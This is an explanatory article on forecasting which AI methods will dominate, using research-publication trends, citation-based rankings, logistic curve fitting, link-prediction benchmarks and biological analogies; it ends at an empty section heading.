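# Forecasting which AI methods will dominate from research trends and from biological evolution

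## What it means to forecast a winning AI method

The leading method in artificial intelligence (AI) has changed several times since research began in 1956, and people keep trying to predict the next one. A method here means any technique for building an AI system, whether it concerns the layout of computations inside the system, the way developers train it, or the way they assemble the finished product. Forecasters rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. One is the record of AI research, including what researchers publish, how fast results improve, and how earlier methods rose and fell. The other is biology, because evolution has already produced intelligence, and how it did so may offer clues to engineers.

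### Neural networks and how they learn

Early AI was mostly symbolic: programmers wrote the rules by hand. This worked well for chess. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the rules of chess fit on one sheet of paper, but nobody could write down rules for recognising a chess piece from any angle, in any light. Tasks like recognising the piece needed programs that learn from examples, and almost all notable programs of this kind are now neural networks.

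A neural network consists of simple units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and sends the output to the next layer. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, and nudging every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. Programmers don't specify what each layer detects. In an image network, for example, the first layers might come to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts.

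Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, and each next word provides a correct answer to compare with its guess. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outcomes, which gives it far less feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, generates perhaps a million tokens (word fragments) on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, then receives a pass-or-fail grade containing less than one bit of information. Labs still use reinforcement learning because it works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use,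 and less from size alone.

Most leading models are transformers, a design from 2017 built around an operation called attention. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes how attention works. For each position in a text, the model compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every other position. It scales the match scores so that they add up to one, then uses them as weights to average the information at those positions. A translation model producing one French word can therefore draw on the relevant English words wherever they are in the sentence.

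### Three levels of method

The transformer is an architecture, a fixed arrangement of computations inside a model. Its rivals include state-space models. *Priming* (2026) explains that these store and access past context in a fundamentally different way, by carrying forward a running state and updating it at each step. A training recipe is the data, objective and procedure that set a model's weights, and two labs can train the same architecture with very different recipes. System design covers how developers combine models, tools and memory into something people use. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

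A forecast can be right at one of these levels and wrong at another. A famous example is the set of predictions that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the people who built the field of neural networks, made at the end of a review in *Nature*. At the time, the successes of neural networks came mostly from supervised learning, in which people label every training example. Their forecast about the recipe was that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, would become far more important in the longer term, since people and animals mostly discover the structure of the world by watching it. They also expected much of the future progress in vision to come from combining convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time and keep a running summary. The combined system would learn where to look, much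 as people move their eyes around a scene to see each part sharply. They expected language systems to use recurrent networks too, and to improve once they learned to attend to one part of a text at a time.

Six years later, in their Turing lecture, the same three researchers called the transformer the dominant architecture in many applications. The language systems built on it all learned first by predicting missing words, with no human labels, as the forecast about training had suggested. The forecast about architecture was wrong for language, though reasonable, because the three had identified attention as the missing ingredient but attached it to a design that the transformer later replaced.

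Both predictions were based on how people and animals learn or see, so the biological argument alone was not enough to tell the good prediction from the bad one.

### What counts as winning

A method is dominant when it leads by some stated measure. Four common measures are share of research papers, best results on benchmarks (standard tests), computing power spent on training, and use in deployed products. A method can lead by one measure and trail by another. By the late 1990s, as LeCun and colleagues recount, a system built around a convolutional network was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Yet mainstream computer-vision researchers largely shunned such networks until 2012, when one almost halved the error rate of its best rivals in the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising a thousand kinds of object. A forecaster in 1999 would probably have done better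 to look at what banks were using than to ask the specialists.

Two measures of performance can rank methods in opposite order. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), relays that GPT-4.5 has the better loss, 0.876 against about 0.902, but the worse score on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 137 against 149. The older GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Whether better pretraining or more reinforcement learning counts as the winning method therefore depends on which measure is used.

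### Which method, when, and how capable

Forecasting which AI method will win is different from forecasting when machines will reach a given level or how capable they will be by a given date. Convolutional networks were already in use in the early 1990s but took over computer vision two decades later, so an early backer could have chosen the right method and still been badly wrong about the timing. Hardware forecasts estimate timing without identifying a method. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) guessed that computers were a factor of a million short of the brain, or about thirty years of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity. He warned that computing power was "not the whole story", because researchers still had to work out the principles of learning.

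Capability trends also don't show which method will produce future gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index of model ability and finds that it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and with a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier trend in early 2024 would have given too low a forecast and no sign of the shift toward reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

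Which method wins matters in practice for safety research because a safeguard often assumes one kind of system. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A cap on loss would therefore leave labs free to improve their models through reinforcement learning, and give them a reason to do more of it.

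Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape such a cap for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining performance, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed labs behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from given, the cap could at most halve the pace. Architecture also matters to safety tools, because a technique that reads a transformer's attention scores can't be used on a layer without attention.

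### Evidence from trends

Counting papers is the simplest way to look for a trend, and two forecasts from 2019 relied on it. Another way is to plot performance over time. Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured change will continue in the same form, so it works only until the form changes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out data from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, fell steadily by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. The trend broke in February 2026, with no sign of the change in the previous four years of data, and the logarithm then fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

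The third source is past successions of methods. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as the predecessors of today's deep neural networks. These form a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new one. Three changes of leader in the 69 years from 1956 to 2025 average one every 23 years. An estimate from three events is very imprecise, however. If changes occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from one every eight years to one in more than a century. The count also depends on how broadly methods are grouped. The list does not include the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which happened entirely within the deep-learning era.

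A base rate suggests that today's leading AI method will eventually be replaced, but not which method will replace it. Jensen and colleagues think successors are often obvious only in retrospect, partly because a method's early advocates focus on what it can do and its limits show up later. They describe six candidates, including neuro-symbolic AI (neural networks combined with explicit logic) and embodied AI (systems that learn through a physical body), and call them "possible, but not necessarily likely".

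### Evidence from evolution

Arguments from evolution come in four forms, and they support quite different conclusions.

The most modest argument from biology is that human intelligence arises from large networks of fairly simple cells that learn by adjusting their connections, so a network of that general kind can be intelligent. Bengio and colleagues give this observation as the original motive for neural-network research. It is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not rule out other designs or show when neural networks will succeed.

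Forecasters can also use evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to find intelligence. If they can work out roughly how much computation natural selection performed in producing human brains, a computer that repeated the search should need about as much, and engineers who search more cleverly should need less. This estimate suffers from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only outcomes that produced observers can be observed. People would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet even if it fails on almost every planet.

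Biology can also serve as a precedent for a particular design, and convolutional networks are the strongest example, since their layers were directly inspired by two types of cell in the visual cortex. Čevora disputes the general rule that imitating biology raises the odds of success. He argues that more detailed models of neurons, and networks that communicate in discrete spikes as brain cells do, had brought AI no advantage by 2019, and that the main advances lay in how people train networks. Researchers also disagree about whether the rectified linear unit, a simple function that made deep networks much easier to train, is biologically realistic. Bengio and colleagues note that neuroscientists had long hypothesised it, but Čevora finds it implausible because its output grows without limit and a real neuron's firing rate cannot. LeCun compared the problem to building aeroplanes, which share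 the principles of bird flight but have no feathers and do not flap. It is hard to know in advance which biological features a successful design needs.

The fourth form treats competition among products as natural selection, without comparing AI to brains. Companies release variants, customers and funders support some of them, and developers copy the ones that survive. Forecasters predict the winner by asking what the market rewards. The analogy is loose because engineers change their designs on purpose and borrow freely from rivals, which most animals cannot do.

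### How to score a forecast

Four questions apply to any such forecast, whatever evidence lies behind it:

- What did the forecaster predict, and at which level: architecture, training recipe or system design?
- By what date?
- By what measure of dominance?
- Did it do better than a simple alternative, such as "the current leader stays"?

If the leading approach changes once every 23 years on average, someone who always predicts no change over the next five years will be right about four times in five without any insight. Correctly predicting a change therefore deserves much more credit than correctly predicting continuity.

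The 2015 predictions do unevenly on this test. They gave no measure of success and no firm dates, only "the longer term" and "the next few years". They beat the simple alternative on the training recipe, where it would have backed supervised learning. On architecture they mostly matched it, since convolutional and recurrent networks already led in 2015, and both were wrong about language. A later wager on whether transformers would still lead in 2027 at least fixed its date in advance.

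## Two forecasts made in 2019 by counting papers

Two forecasts about AI methods in early 2019 relied on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. In January the journalist Karen Hao suggested that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, might soon lose its lead. In March a team led by the computer scientist Steffen Eger predicted that the leading topics would stay in the lead. Hao's forecast has failed so far. Eger's team was right about text generation and wrong about the best-known method for generating images. It also did not predict the rise of the transformer, even though it had ranked a transformer paper second in language research.

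### A new leader every decade

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published in MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in every abstract from arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to November 2018. Around 2000, words connected with hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", gave way to words such as "data" and "performance". Projects that tried to write down common sense as rules had turned out to need far too many rules. Neural networks gained a growing lead over other learning methods after their success in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Mentions of reinforcement learning rose a few years later, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

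The forecast itself rested less on these counts than on a list of the methods that had led in each decade:

| Period | Leading method |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic methods |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems (large collections of hand-written rules) |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks (diagrams of how events change each other's probability) |
| 2000s | Support vector machines (which separate categories by the widest possible gap) |
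| 2010s | Neural networks |

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, which would end deep learning's lead. Neither named a successor. Researchers disagreed about whether an older technique would return or a new one would appear.

The word counts cannot confirm the first three rows of the list, because arXiv's AI section goes back only to 1993. Hao also reports "steady competition" among several methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which doesn't seem to match the list's ten years of Bayesian networks followed by ten years of support vector machines.

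*Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) provides a separate check. It used software to sort about 61,000 abstracts from leading machine learning conferences and journals into 22 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. From 1987 to 2000, the largest topics were planning and reasoning, and two kinds of neural-network research. Neural networks declined as support vector machines spread from the mid-1990s, then recovered from about 2010. Bayesian inference grew mainly after 2000, a decade later than in Hao's list. The sample includes several journals and conferences devoted to neural networks, which inflates their share, but even allowing for that, it is hard to find a decade in which Bayesian methods dominated.

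The rows also differ in breadth. A support vector machine is one algorithm, while "neural networks" covers a large family that can stay dominant even as its members replace each other. Symbolic methods and knowledge-based systems both relied on hand-written rules, so they could just as well count as a single twenty-year period of dominance, which would change any base rate drawn from the list.

There was also an economic reason to doubt that the pattern would continue. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes how economies of scale may narrow AI research, because wider adoption of a technology makes it more attractive than its competitors. By 2019 deep learning had its own chips, software libraries and a generation of students who had learned little else, while support vector machines had never had resources on that scale.

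### Ranking papers by how fast they gather citations

Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) collected about 4,800 papers on language and 12,400 on machine learning, all from June 2017 to December 2018. They wanted to find the influential ones, but a raw citation count favours papers that have been around longer. They therefore gave each paper a z-score, which compares it only with papers in the same field from within ten days of its own date:

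z = (the paper's citations − the average for its group) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's counts spread around their average. Suppose the neighbouring papers average 2 citations with a standard deviation of 1.5. A paper with 20 citations then scores (20 − 2) ÷ 1.5 = 12, which is very high. Because of this adjustment, BERT, a Google language model that had been out for only a few months, scored 12.0 with 20 citations, while an older paper on representing words as numbers scored 11.2 with 261.

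The physicist Mark Newman, who devised this use of the score, had found that after five years, the 50 papers with the highest early scores had 15 times as many citations as the average paper in a control group that started with the same number. His evidence was about individual papers, but the 2019 forecast was about topics. To identify topics, a member of the team read the top 100 abstracts in each field and labelled each by its task, method and goal. The team then assumed that the most common labels would remain the most common in the "short- and mid-term".

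Eger and colleagues expected text generation, which included translation, dialogue, summarisation and predicting the next word, to lead language research. They also speculated that text representation, the work of turning words and sentences into useful lists of numbers, would slowly decline after dominating most of the 2010s. For machine learning in general, they expected reinforcement learning and adversarial methods to remain dominant. Adversarial methods include ways of tricking a neural network into mistakes, defences against those tricks, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. Only 5% of the top language abstracts mentioned reinforcement learning, and the team left open whether it would ever become popular in language research.

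A few citations can move a young paper far up the ranking, which is a weakness. The top paper on the language list described an emotion-detection contest and had 18 citations, many of them probably from the contestants' write-ups.

BERT ranked second. The annotator recorded its method as "Transformer", which became the most important architecture of the following years, and its task as text representation, a category the team expected to shrink. The team mostly analysed language papers by task and machine learning papers by method, because they were easiest to classify that way. The language forecast therefore covered only tasks and could not include a new architecture, even one whose paper ranked near the top.

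### Neural networks kept the lead

*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched titles and abstracts across all the sciences for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four broad domains studied. Convolutional networks levelled off and then declined after 2021, while language models have risen fastest since 2022.

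Hao's article was about the end of deep learning, but deep learning still leads. Domingos could cite the fall of convolutional networks as the change of leader that the list predicted, but the transformers that replaced them in many tasks are deep neural networks too. Predicting that deep learning would stay in the lead has been more accurate than the article's forecast for seven years. The forecast could still come true in the three years left in the 2020s, but that would hardly be "soon".

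Conference papers give a closer view of what happened within deep learning. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. Dividing their topic counts by the yearly totals gives these shares:

| Year | All papers | Language models | Diffusion models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
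| 2022 | 8,733 | under 4% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | not given | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Text generation took over language research, as Eger's team had predicted. When the team, with some new members, ranked papers from the first half of 2023, at least 18 of the top 20 centred on large language models (Eger, Leiter and colleagues, 2023). At ACL, the main conference on language, papers labelled as being about these models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. The prediction held for the broad category, but machine translation, one of the most prominent tasks in 2018, peaked at ACL in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. General-purpose models now do much of the work that specialised systems used to do.

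Keyword counts also understate how widely a very common method is used. Khanbayov and Kurban find only modest, uneven growth for "transformer" as a separate topic during the years when transformers became the standard architecture. Few authors list a keyword for something so common. Someone tracking only that keyword could easily have concluded that interest was fading.

### Reinforcement learning left and came back

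Reinforcement learning stayed among the leading topics, as Eger's team expected, but its share of conference papers barely grew, from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025. The number of papers rose steadily over that period, from about 138 to 1,202, mostly because the conferences grew about eightfold. Khanbayov and Kurban present the rise as smooth, compounding growth, in contrast to the sudden surge of language models. Reinforcement learning was the most common single label across the five conferences until language models overtook it in 2024.

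Reinforcement learning's path was less steady in language research. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) applied the z-score to papers from January 2023 to September 2024, and none of the titles in their top 40 mentions reinforcement learning. The seventh-ranked paper was on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences without reinforcement learning. But developers still used reinforcement learning to turn several of the language models on the list into helpful chat assistants.

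Reinforcement learning then became popular again. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had voted up, about 2 to 3% of everything on arXiv. Reinforcement learning became the leading topic among these papers by mid-2025, as researchers adopted it to train language models to reason. In 2023, a forecaster answering the question that Eger's team had left open in 2019 would probably have said that reinforcement learning didn't suit language, and would have been wrong two years later.

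### Diffusion models replaced adversarial networks

A GAN contains two neural networks that are trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator distinguishes generated images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator misclassifies as real, and the discriminator has to improve in response. In 2018 this was the most impressive way to make realistic pictures, and the machine learning paper that Eger and colleagues ranked first used it to create faces of celebrities who did not exist.

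During the training of a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To create a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This takes many steps where a GAN needs only one, but training is much more reliable because the network always has a fixed target. A GAN's two networks have to stay in balance, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image that the other network happens to classify as real.

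Almost no papers at the five conferences concerned diffusion models before 2021. After a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, the number rose to about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. A GAN paper had ranked first by citations in 2018, but when Leiter and colleagues repeated the ranking within six years, four of the top 40 papers concerned diffusion and none concerned GANs.

Eger's team had also predicted, more broadly, that machine learning would turn from classifying data to generating it, and this prediction held up well. But they were wrong to assume that the method leading in 2018 would bring about that change. Diffusion models have since changed too. Du and colleagues find that researchers have been replacing the convolutional network inside many of them with a transformer.

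### The trends of 2016, revisited in 2021

An older list shows how a description of trends can avoid being wrong. In 2016 a panel of experts for AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, described eleven "hot" areas of research. AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* lists them as large-scale machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics, computer vision, language processing, collaborative systems, crowdsourcing, the mathematics of games and voting, the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices), and neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain).

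The panel said these areas were getting attention at the time and were not necessarily the most important. It did not rank them or set dates. The eleven areas covered so much of the field that the eventual leader was almost certain to be among them. Some of the descriptions have proved accurate. The panel noted that language research was moving toward systems that could hold a dialogue, six years before ChatGPT. It also thought a "larger wave" might come once deep networks could run on dedicated neuromorphic hardware. Ten years later, the leading models still run on graphics processors and other conventional digital chips.

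A new panel annotated the 2016 list in 2021 but did not assess which of the eleven areas had gained or lost ground. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) is mainly about other changes. It notes that governments had come to treat AI as a matter of national security, and that harms the 2016 panel had mentioned as possibilities had since become real. The 2016 list also could not have included the transformer, which appeared a year later.

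### How to extend a share into the future

None of these forecasts used a formula. Someone who wants a number usually starts from a method's share of papers or sales, since raw counts rise whenever the whole field grows. A share cannot pass 100%, so a straight line is a poor guide, and the standard tool is logistic substitution. It assumes that a method spreads faster when more people already use it, because there are more users to copy, and slower when few people are left to convert. If p is the share and r is a constant, then

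rate of change of p = r × p × (1 − p)

The result is an S-shaped curve. Plotting ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, turns it into a straight line that rises by r every year, so two data points are enough to determine it.

Suppose a method grows from 5% to 20% of papers in three years. The logarithm of its odds rises from −2.94 to −1.39, or 0.52 a year. At that rate, it will reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% share, in 1.39 ÷ 0.52, or about 2.7 more years. If the second reading were 17% instead, the logarithm would have risen by only 0.45 a year, and reaching 50% would take another 3.5 years. A slightly different list of keywords could easily change the reading by those three percentage points, which move the date by ten months.

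A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the method will eventually reach 100%, although many methods suit only part of a field. If this one can never exceed 25%, the right curve uses ln(p/(0.25 − p)) instead. That curve also passes through the readings of 5% and 20%, but 2.7 years later it is at about 24%, and it never reaches 50%. Both curves fit the two readings exactly, so we can't tell from them which curve is right. The difference shows only once growth begins to slow, and by then the forecast has lost much of its value.

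Diffusion models are a real example. Their share of conference papers rose from 1.5% in 2022 to 11.8% in 2024. Extending those two figures with the standard formula gives 29% for 2025, and using only the slower growth of the final year gives 21%. The actual share was 10.6%, slightly below 2024, although the number of papers had risen by almost a quarter. Diffusion is mainly used to generate images, video and similar data, so there was little reason to expect it to dominate a conference on language.

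The formula also cannot account for a rival that does not exist yet. It divides the field into the method and everything else. In 2018 a forecaster could have fitted one curve to the share of papers on GANs and others to the shares of competing methods. But diffusion's share was practically zero, and the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, so the forecaster would have had no line to extend for diffusion.

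Research topics may also rise and fall faster than yearly counts can show. Du and colleagues estimate that a typical topic takes eight months to reach its peak share and then loses half of that share within a month. The second figure probably overstates the drop, because they included topics with as few as 15 papers in total. The best month of such a small topic is partly luck, so the next month will usually look like a collapse. Longer-lasting topics don't follow this pattern. In Leiter and colleagues' ranking, 45% of the top 40 papers changed in eight months, but language models remained the main subject throughout.

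### How well counting works when someone tests it

A topic's future size is much easier to predict than how much that size will change. In *What's next?*, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023) tried to forecast the share of publications that each of 125 mostly biomedical topics would have five years later. A simple model that used only the earlier share explained 97% of the variation in future shares, because big topics tend to stay big. The same approach explained 0.4% of the variation in how much the shares changed.

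The forecasts improved when Ofer and colleagues added patents, the balance between review articles and original research, and a language model's representation of each topic's name. With these additions, the team explained 45% of the variation in changes and predicted the direction correctly 88% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing "up". An unusually high proportion of reviews tended to signal a decline, perhaps because people write reviews once a subject has matured. These results may somewhat overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the team chose topics that were still active and so left out many that had vanished.

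Eger's team made the easier kind of forecast, that large topics would stay large. Hao and Domingos made the harder kind, and their reasoning was of little use because a list of past changes doesn't show which topics are about to rise.

Khanbayov and Kurban have tried to find such information in the counts themselves. Their test flags an AI topic if it is at most three years old, has grown at least 2.5-fold in a recent year, appears at three or more of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set these thresholds with data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. Of the 71 topics flagged, 19 (27%) at least tripled their yearly count by 2025, compared with 30 of all 223 topics (13.5%). The test missed the other 11 topics that tripled, including some older ones such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

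Doubling the odds is useful to a student choosing a subject, but nearly three out of four alarms were false. The threshold was also fairly low. The conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple its paper count while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

Unlike the 2019 forecasts, this one includes dates and numbers. The test, applied to the 2025 papers, identifies reasoning, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before it answers) among the topics to watch over 2026–2028. Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning to become a dominant topic by 2026 or 2027, possibly with 500 or more papers a year, up from 216 in 2025.

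## Programs trained to predict AI research

Khanbayov and Kurban chose the warning signs in their test by hand, but a program can learn from thousands of past cases which signs tend to come before a result. Researchers have trained such programs to predict what the field will study next and which of two ideas will do better in an experiment. The second task is harder and closer to forecasting which method will dominate.

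### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

Science4Cast, a 2021 competition that grew into a benchmark, treats AI research as a network of concepts. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues built the network from 143,000 arXiv papers dated 1992 to 2020 (*Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, 2022). Software extracted key phrases from the titles and abstracts, and the team removed those that were not concepts, leaving 64,719 concepts. They linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both in its title or abstract, and gave the link the paper's date. The network has almost 18 million links.

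A program receives the network from an earlier year, along with 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet mentioned together. It has to rank the pairs by how likely they are to become linked. In the competition, the network ran through the end of 2017 and the program had to predict links formed by 2020. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that later became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

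Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods. Five feed a learning program features that a person has chosen, such as how many links each concept has and how many neighbours two concepts share. Two use a single feature and no learning. The other three are end-to-end, meaning they derive their own features from the raw network, and one of them uses a transformer.

Methods that combined hand-chosen features with machine learning scored highest, up to 0.93. The team was surprised that no end-to-end method beat them. *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Lu, 2022) describes the winning entry, which blended many small decision trees with a graph neural network.

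Most of this accuracy comes from popularity. One of the two methods without learning just adds up the links that each concept already has:

score = links of concept A + links of concept B

*Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) reports an AUC close to 0.9 for this kind of rule, which only adds two numbers. A fuller version of the same entry came fourth, less than 0.01 behind the winner. According to *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025), a later program scored 0.9088, enough for second place, so the winning score was probably about 0.91 or 0.92. The more complex programs therefore improved on the simple rule by only a few hundredths. Ofer and colleagues had a similar result when they forecast the size of topics.

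Accuracy also varied a lot from year to year. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022), which describes one of the ten methods, reports that the organisers' example program, trained on links formed by 2014, scored 0.72 on the links of 2017 and 0.88 on those of 2020. Valente could not explain the difference. A test on the 2017 links would have been a poor guide to how well the program would do three years later.

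### Attention and success

A link forms whether an abstract reports that a combination of two concepts worked, reports that it failed, or merely compares the two. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link doesn't show how important it is. Many of the concepts aren't techniques. The ten with the most connections include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". "Neural network" became the most connected concept in 2005, in the middle of the decade that Hao's list assigns to support vector machines.

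A program with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Only about 1 to 3% of the pairs in Science4Cast became linked. Suppose the figure is 2%, and a program catches 80% of the real links while wrongly flagging 10% of the other pairs, which is typical of an AUC around 0.93. Out of 10 million pairs, it flags 160,000 correctly and 980,000 wrongly, so about one in seven flagged pairs is correct. In the materials-science test, only 307 of 2 million pairs became linked within three years. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, about one in 800 flagged pairs would be correct.

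Language models can forecast whole ideas instead of pairs of phrases. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which has 624 episodes, one for each of 12 monthly cut-off dates in each of 52 machine learning topics. In each episode, a model reads material from before the cut-off and writes five ideas. Another language model compares these with papers from roughly the next four months and counts an idea as realised if a paper closely matches its problem and method.

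When GPT-4.1 worked from recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas came true in 49% of episodes, compared with 76% when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of the field. The small open model Qwen2.5-14B reached 95% with such a summary, but its ideas were vaguer. In a sample of 832 ideas from several models, the most specific group came true 21% of the time and the vaguest group 41%. A prediction as vague as "researchers will improve reasoning in language models" is almost bound to be right. The success rate also depends on how close a match is required. For another model, Qwen3.5-9B, requiring the closest level of match cut the rate from 53% to 5%.

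IdeaForecastBench, like Science4Cast, measures attention. An idea counts as realised even if the paper that tries it finds only a tiny improvement.

### Predicting which of two ideas performs better

A program needs examples with known results to learn to predict which ideas will succeed. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from papers at major AI conferences. A language model described both ideas without mentioning their results. The idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks counted as the better one, and every pair had at least three. The team used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and hired students to check the test pairs against the original papers.

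The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the 6,000 pairs and let it look up earlier papers. For comparison, they recruited 25 specialists in language research. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority decided the answer.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, with 869 pairs for testing. Each pair concerns a single benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, and also tried it on subjects outside language research, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules.

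| Test | Comparison | Comparison's accuracy | Fine-tuned model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,585 pairs from conference papers | GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | about 52% | 77.0% |
| 45 of those pairs, on language research | Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | None | None | 63.6% |
| 869 pairs from leaderboards | GPT-5 without fine-tuning | 61.1% | 77.1% |
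| 705 leaderboard pairs from other subjects | GPT-5 without fine-tuning | 46.0% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but that depends on the kind of guessing. In both studies a model saw each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and was counted right only if it picked the correct idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would be right on 25% of pairs. One that picked the same idea both times, but for an irrelevant reason, would be right on 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 52%, which is well above the first figure and about level with the second.

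On 45 pairs, the fine-tuned model got 29 right and the experts got 22, but this is limited evidence that the model predicts better. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from 50% to 77%, and choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers would have given 27 correct pairs. The comparison does suggest that this kind of prediction is very hard for people, including those who have published on the topic.

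The unpublished ideas are the fairest test because their results could not have been available to any model. They came from an earlier experiment in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model was right about 21 of the 33 pairs (64%), but the interval of 47% to 78% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether their model relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, and the model did about as well when the older idea was better. Across 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, its average accuracy was 81% when the shortcut favoured the right answer and 69% when it favoured the wrong one. So the model seems to use such features somewhat but not to depend on them.

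Models without fine-tuning have since improved. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the score of a working program. The models correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 69% to 82% of the changes, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. This was probably easier than choosing between two serious proposals, because the team intended half of the changes to make the score worse.

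### From a pair to the leader of a field

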